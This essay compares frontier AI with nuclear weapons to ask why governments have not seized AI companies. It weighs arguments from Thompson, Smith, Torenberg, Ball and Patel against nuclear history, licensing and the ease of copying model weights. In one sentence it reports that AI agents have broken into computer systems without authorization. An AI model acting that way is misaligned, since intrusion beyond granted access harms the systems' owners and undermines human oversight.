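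The treaty's failures mostly come from its dependence on consent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq did join, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors found a large weapons program at places it had not declared. The IAEA then asked governments to accept wider inspections, though they could refuse. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

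Many countries without nuclear weapons also complain that the five have not properly kept their side of the bargain. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they had at the height of the Cold War, but each still has thousands. No international body has ever owned the dangerous plants, although the board of 1946 proposed it. Governments own them or license companies to run them, and the IAEA inspects what those governments have agreed to show.

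## If AI were as dangerous as nuclear weapons, would the state have seized it?

No government has let a private company own nuclear weapons. Several writers have drawn conclusions about AI from this, and their reasoning comes down to three steps:

1. States do not tolerate private superweapons, meaning weapons that could rival a state's own armed forces.
2. States tolerate private AI companies.
3. So either frontier AI is not a superweapon, or officials do not think it is one, or they will seize it before long.

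The conclusion leaves out two possibilities. Officials might recognize a superweapon but lack the power to take it, or they might control it without owning it, as they control commercial reactors through licenses. Even with these added, the argument does not show which possibility is true. Someone who thinks the companies exaggerate will conclude that AI is not a superweapon, while someone who thinks officials are not paying attention will conclude that they have failed to recognize one. The claim that a seizure is still coming is hard to test without a deadline, because the seizure could always happen later.

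### Private superweapons

In January 2026, Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Ben Thompson took the comparison literally in March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. His Stratechery article *Anthropic and Alignment* begins by arguing that international rules matter only if someone can enforce them, and that nuclear weapons change which countries can coerce others. The United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

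Thompson argues that if AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military", and no state will accept that from a company that insists on its independence. He thinks the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about military use to Congress and the president.

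Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the US military. His argument is a forecast, so it could still be right even if the government left Anthropic alone in 2026. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) notes that he meant to describe how states behave, not to defend what the Department of War did. *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (Thompson, 2026) acknowledges an important difference between the two technologies, which is that the government paid for nuclear weapons from the start, whereas private companies developed AI for civilian markets and the government is just another customer. Thompson still expects the government to demand control of any sufficiently powerful technology, and to use coercion if its purchases do not give it enough leverage.

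Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that a state needs a monopoly on force, because if a private militia can defeat the army, the government can no longer make laws or protect anyone. A single nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop its owner from destroying a city. Smith therefore expects any state to try to seize control of frontier AI "as soon as it becomes likely" that the technology will become a weapon of mass destruction.

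This prediction, that a state will act as soon as a danger becomes likely, is hard to reconcile with Smith's guess that governments have not acted because nobody has yet used AI agents as weapons. He compares AI agents to airliners before September 11, 2001, which suggests that states wait for an attack. Smith could reply that governments notice threats to their own power sooner than threats to the public. That may be true, but his essay does not show it.

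His two worries also need different remedies. Taking over Anthropic could keep the company from becoming more powerful than the government. But it would not help stop an angry teenager from using an AI agent to obtain a deadly virus unless the government also restricted who could use the model.

Erik Torenberg (2026) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz turns the argument into a thought experiment in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. He imagines President Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan that could cause millions of casualties. Truman gets a call from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private company backed by venture capital. The company has just tested an atomic bomb and has two more ready.

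Truman wants to buy both. Oppenheimer will allow a demonstration in an uninhabited place, but not the bombs' use on cities. He offers a bomb with a switch that disarms it near a population center. The company would keep its own bombs and be able to disable the switch. Torenberg admits that it isn't obvious what Truman should do, but he thinks anyone who objects to government control has to explain why someone else deserves the power more.

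The weakest step in Torenberg's essay is his claim that the government's ownership of the Manhattan Project was "circumstantial." McBombalds, his hypothetical company, would have needed about $2 billion to build a product that only one customer could lawfully buy. In 1939, Union Carbide would not even risk about $2,000 worth of graphite on a chain reaction. Torenberg starts when the company already has the bomb, so he skips the years in which the government gained control by paying for everything.

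The thought experiment is also about who may use a finished weapon, not who may build one. Andreessen Horowitz can therefore demand broad military access to AI and still fund campaigns against AI regulation. Thompson's first outcome also covers only use, since Anthropic could let the military use Claude without restriction and still fully control how it trains the next model.

### Property, factories and rivals

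Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration in 2025, objected to the government's methods. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he agrees that it sounds wrong for a company to limit how the military uses technology, but points out that defense contracts routinely do this. A telecommunications company may exclude certain countries, and an aircraft maker may certify a jet only for certain conditions. Anthropic's limits looked more like policy than engineering, and Ball thinks the military should probably refuse such terms, which it could have done by canceling the contract.

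Ball argues that punishing a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms undermines private property. Suppose the military asked Google for every person's search history and threatened to ruin the company if it refused. Even if the government offered to pay, Google would not really own the data if it could not set the price or refuse to sell.

Thompson could accept all of this, because he is predicting what states do when they feel threatened. Another part of Ball's essay is more damaging to Thompson's argument. Ball wrote that the administration thought AI's abilities had begun to plateau in the summer of 2025 and saw AI as a "normal" technology. If so, officials attacked Anthropic without believing it was building a superweapon, so their attack is poor evidence of how states respond to one. Ball had worked with some of these officials but was also angry with them, and the administration's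 mood changed a month later when Anthropic announced Mythos.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, makes a democratic case for government control, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Ball answers that control by the government differs from control by the people, and that the gap between them has widened. Company control is not control by the people either, since customers and shareholders do not represent the public.

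The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel accepts the first step of the seizure argument, that if only one private company could build nuclear weapons, the government would not let it veto their use. But *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) gives two reasons why AI companies are not in that position.

The first is that AI has thousands of uses, so it resembles industrialization more than a single weapon. Industrialization led to chemical weapons, bombers and eventually nuclear bombs, but free societies banned or regulated particular weapons rather than giving their governments the right to requisition any factory they wanted. Patel would regulate AI in the same way, by prohibiting destructive uses such as cyberattacks.

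Patel's history is incomplete, because free societies did take over industry in wartime. The US government ran the country's railroads from the end of 1917 until 1920. Industrialization also took generations, which gave governments time to learn from each new weapon. Chakravorti (2026), in Foreign Policy, compares AI to nuclear weapons instead, citing systemic risks, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. But two technologies can be similarly dangerous and have different owners, because the danger does not determine who paid to develop them.

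Patel's other reason is that the government can choose among several suppliers. It did not need to coerce Anthropic when half a dozen competitors could have sold it a similar model. He would change his mind if one company gained such a large lead that it might take over the world. So he and Thompson disagree more about how concentrated the industry will become than about how states behave. For now, the evidence favors Patel, since even Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though AI that speeds up its own development could widen that gap.

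Competition also means that a government does not have to own the best model to gain a great deal of power from AI. Patel estimates what it would cost to monitor 100 million American surveillance cameras. He assumes that a model examines one image from each camera every ten seconds. Each image takes about 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process data, and a million tokens cost 10 cents. One camera records about 3.15 million such images a year, so the annual cost is:

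100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 tokens × ($0.10 / 1 million tokens) ≈ $32 billion

Patel rounds this to $30 billion and expects the price of a given ability to fall tenfold every year, which would bring the total to about $30 million after three years. By then a freely available model would be good enough, so the government could go ahead even if a few leading companies refused to help. He concludes that the public needs laws against mass surveillance, whoever owns the models.

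Some critics see hypocrisy in this. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Rob Wiblin, who has spent years calling for more oversight of frontier AI, rejects the charge. Supporting a general law that binds every developer is compatible with opposing an attack on one company. Similarly, many of the scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill in 1945 wanted the state, but not the Army, to control atomic energy.

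### Comparing AI with the bomb

Nuclear weapons have become the most common comparison for AI, and many writers are tired of it. M. G. Siegler, a technology writer, wants to retire it. The differences between the two technologies that matter here are those that would make a government more or less likely to take a technology from its owners.

The clearest difference is that private companies paid for frontier AI and employ most of the people who know how to build it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites a count of notable AI models from 2023 in which companies had built 51 and governments two. When the Trump administration launched its Genesis Mission in 2025, a commentary in the South China Morning Post argued that the United States had gone from "sovereign owner" of the Manhattan Project to "mere tenant" of the technology companies. The contrast is fair, but the government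 never owned these AI models in the first place.

Without World War II, private companies might have owned more nuclear technology. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* imagines a peaceful 1940s in which nobody responds to the first fission experiments by demanding vast sums from the government. Scientists build a few research reactors over several years and gradually begin to ask whether reactors could produce affordable electricity. An electrical company might then have owned several reactors before anyone realized that they could make material for bombs, and its government would have faced a choice much closer to today's choice about AI.

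A government gains less control over an industry by being its first customer than by being its first investor. In 1962, the US government bought practically every integrated circuit that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, yet the chipmakers stayed private. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, whom Thompson mentions as a precedent, limited his researchers' dependence on military money and cut prices to attract civilian buyers. By the late 1960s, civilian buyers bought more than half of the industry's output. AI companies started with civilian customers, so the government has even less power over them as a buyer.

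Governments can also guard nuclear material more easily than AI. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI has a physical bottleneck too, because training requires advanced chips, and Klyman and Piliero regard this as a real similarity. But chips have many ordinary uses and leave no radioactive traces.

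The greater difference is that a finished AI model is easy to copy. Each additional bomb requires more plutonium, whereas someone with a model's weights can copy them in the time it takes to transfer the files. Running many copies at once still takes chips. If the government seized a developer's computers, it could not be sure that it had the only copy, and it could not gain exclusive control of weights the company had already published.

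Governments have tried to control copyable technology before. Until the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for several years without bringing charges, and by 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions. Frontier models are harder to copy than PGP because companies guard the weights, but the episode shows how little a government can do once software has been released.

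Afina and Lewis conclude that inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for AI. They are probably right about finished models but too pessimistic about training, which takes large data centers that inspectors can find. Because model weights can be copied, governments have a reason to intervene during training or before release. Licensing could let them do that, so they have little reason to own the company.

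Civilian use makes a government takeover of AI politically harder. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military activities, because power stations do not need bomb-grade material. AI has no such line, because the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The board that advised Acheson in 1946 wanted international ownership of those plants for this reason. Still, voters did not use enriched uranium at work, whereas a very large number of them use OpenAI's products and would notice a government takeover.

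*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a Foreign Affairs essay's claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a technology as widely usable as AI. Most of the harm from releasing a model comes later, from what other people do with it, whereas the harm from a nuclear strike follows directly from a president's order.

Gibbons still finds one part of the comparison useful. The American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of AI companies make similarly personal decisions about models that could eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. This is as good an argument against nationalization, which could transfer power over AI to the president, as it is against leaving that power with one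 company executive.

It is also unclear when a government would decide that AI had become a superweapon. A country either has nuclear weapons or it does not, and even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous. Each model is somewhat better than the last, so officials who left one in private hands could easily justify leaving the next one there. Even if they believed the warnings about AI's long-run dangers, they might never see a moment that seemed to require seizure.

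Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, whereas nobody could doubt the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their statement needs some revision now that AI agents have broken into computer systems without authorization, but nobody has shown that AI can kill on the scale of Hiroshima.

The Army took over the American nuclear program three years before anyone saw a nuclear explosion, largely because of the MAUD Committee's detailed estimates. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the two bombings. That is true of the 1946 act, which Congress passed by large majorities within a year of the attacks, but state ownership began earlier. The Army's takeover shows that officials can act on a forecast if they trust the people who made it and it is specific enough to plan around, but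 warnings about AI are rarely that specific.

There may never be a single event that proves how dangerous AI is. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's CISAC, argues that harm from AI will look less like a nuclear strike than like nuclear winter, a chain of failures in climate and food supply that could follow a nuclear war. It points to disinformation and political polarization. If that is right, officials who wait for an event like Hiroshima may keep waiting while the damage accumulates.

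Secrecy helped the government take control of the bomb without a public fight. It kept most of Congress from knowing about the project and, as Common Dreams describes, suppressed dissent among the scientists. AI companies, by contrast, advertise what their models can do because they need customers and investors. A president who seized one today would face lawsuits and public protest almost immediately. The companies do keep their training methods secret, but they keep them from the government too.

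War is the last major difference. The United States fought Iran in 2026, but that war did not threaten the country's survival or lead the government to take charge of large parts of the economy, as the Second World War did. Roosevelt's government feared a German bomb and started a state project, while the Trump administration fears Chinese AI and leaves private developers alone. But no American company was building a bomb in 1941, so the government had to start the work itself, whereas in 2026 a takeover might have slowed companies that were already moving fast.

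### Ownership followed the money

The US government had paid for the atomic bomb project during a war, so when Congress made state ownership permanent in 1946, there were hardly any private owners to seize anything from. Nuclear history therefore has no case in which officials discovered that a private company had a superweapon and had to decide what to do about it, so although the first step of the seizure argument is plausible, the bomb is not evidence for it.

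This makes the absence of seizure weak evidence about what officials believe. Roosevelt could act on his belief in the bomb by funding a project that did not yet exist. To act on the warnings about AI, an official would have to take working companies from their owners, compensate the shareholders, keep the researchers from leaving, and continue serving the customers. Many officials who believe the warnings might decide against that. Nuclear history therefore gives us no reason to assume, in the earlier Bayes example, that officials who believe in the danger would rarely hold back.

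The best objection is that governments did take nuclear assets from private owners when they thought the stakes were high enough. In 1942, the Canadian government secretly began buying shares in Eldorado, a private company that mined and refined uranium, and in January 1944 it took over the rest. British ministers rejected ICI's offer to develop nuclear power as a business. The American act of 1946 protected what taxpayers had paid for, but it also barred private companies from owning fissile material they might produce in the future. These governments thought some things were too dangerous for private ownership, whoever had paid for them. If officials today thought the same about AI, we should see at least some comparable steps.

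The objection shows that funding was not the only cause of state ownership. But Eldorado was a small company in a country at war, and its value lay mainly in a mine and a refinery rather than in employees who could leave. ICI had not yet built the business it lost. Neither case resembles taking over a company worth more than a trillion dollars, with customers across the economy and a small group of employees whom competitors would hire.

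A government can also believe a technology is seriously dangerous and still leave it in private hands. Less than ten years after Hiroshima, Congress let companies own reactors, and it later limited their liability for accidents that could kill thousands. Congress considered reactors dangerous, but it wanted nuclear power and thought that licenses and inspections would make private ownership safe enough.

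An AI developer is therefore better compared to a reactor operator. Both can be private, but only the reactor operator needs a license. The absence of licensing suggests more strongly than the absence of seizure that officials don't believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, because licensing would leave the shareholders and researchers in place. It is still not conclusive, since officials may want licensing but fail to get it through Congress.

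Thompson wants Congress to write new laws on how the government may use AI. Gruber (2026) replies that Congress is missing from the whole dispute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows that Congress can move quickly on an unfamiliar technology. But lawmakers today lack the advantages Congress had then, when nearly everyone agreed that the state should have control and the president wanted a law. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The 1946 act came 11 years before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work.

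The nuclear record bears differently on each of the five explanations for why private companies still control frontier AI:

| Explanation | What happened with nuclear technology | What this suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Officials gave physicists little money until a trusted British report estimated a bomb's size, cost and date | Doubt can delay action for years, but specific evidence from trusted experts can end it without a disaster |
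| Capture | Almost no private industry existed in 1946; later the AEC favored the industry it licensed but kept its legal powers | Industry influence may explain weak rules better than private ownership |
| Rivalry and gain | Fear of Germany led to a state project; hopes for commercial power helped open reactors to companies in 1954 | Rivalry does not always favor private firms; expected economic benefits favor them more consistently |
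| Deadlock | Congress passed a law within a year of Hiroshima, when nearly everyone agreed on state control | Congress can act fast after visible proof, but it has neither that proof nor that agreement on AI |
| Lack of power | The government lacked industrial skill, so it hired companies; it had money, war powers and few owners to compensate | Lack of skill alone does not prevent state control, but existing owners, staff and customers make a takeover harder |
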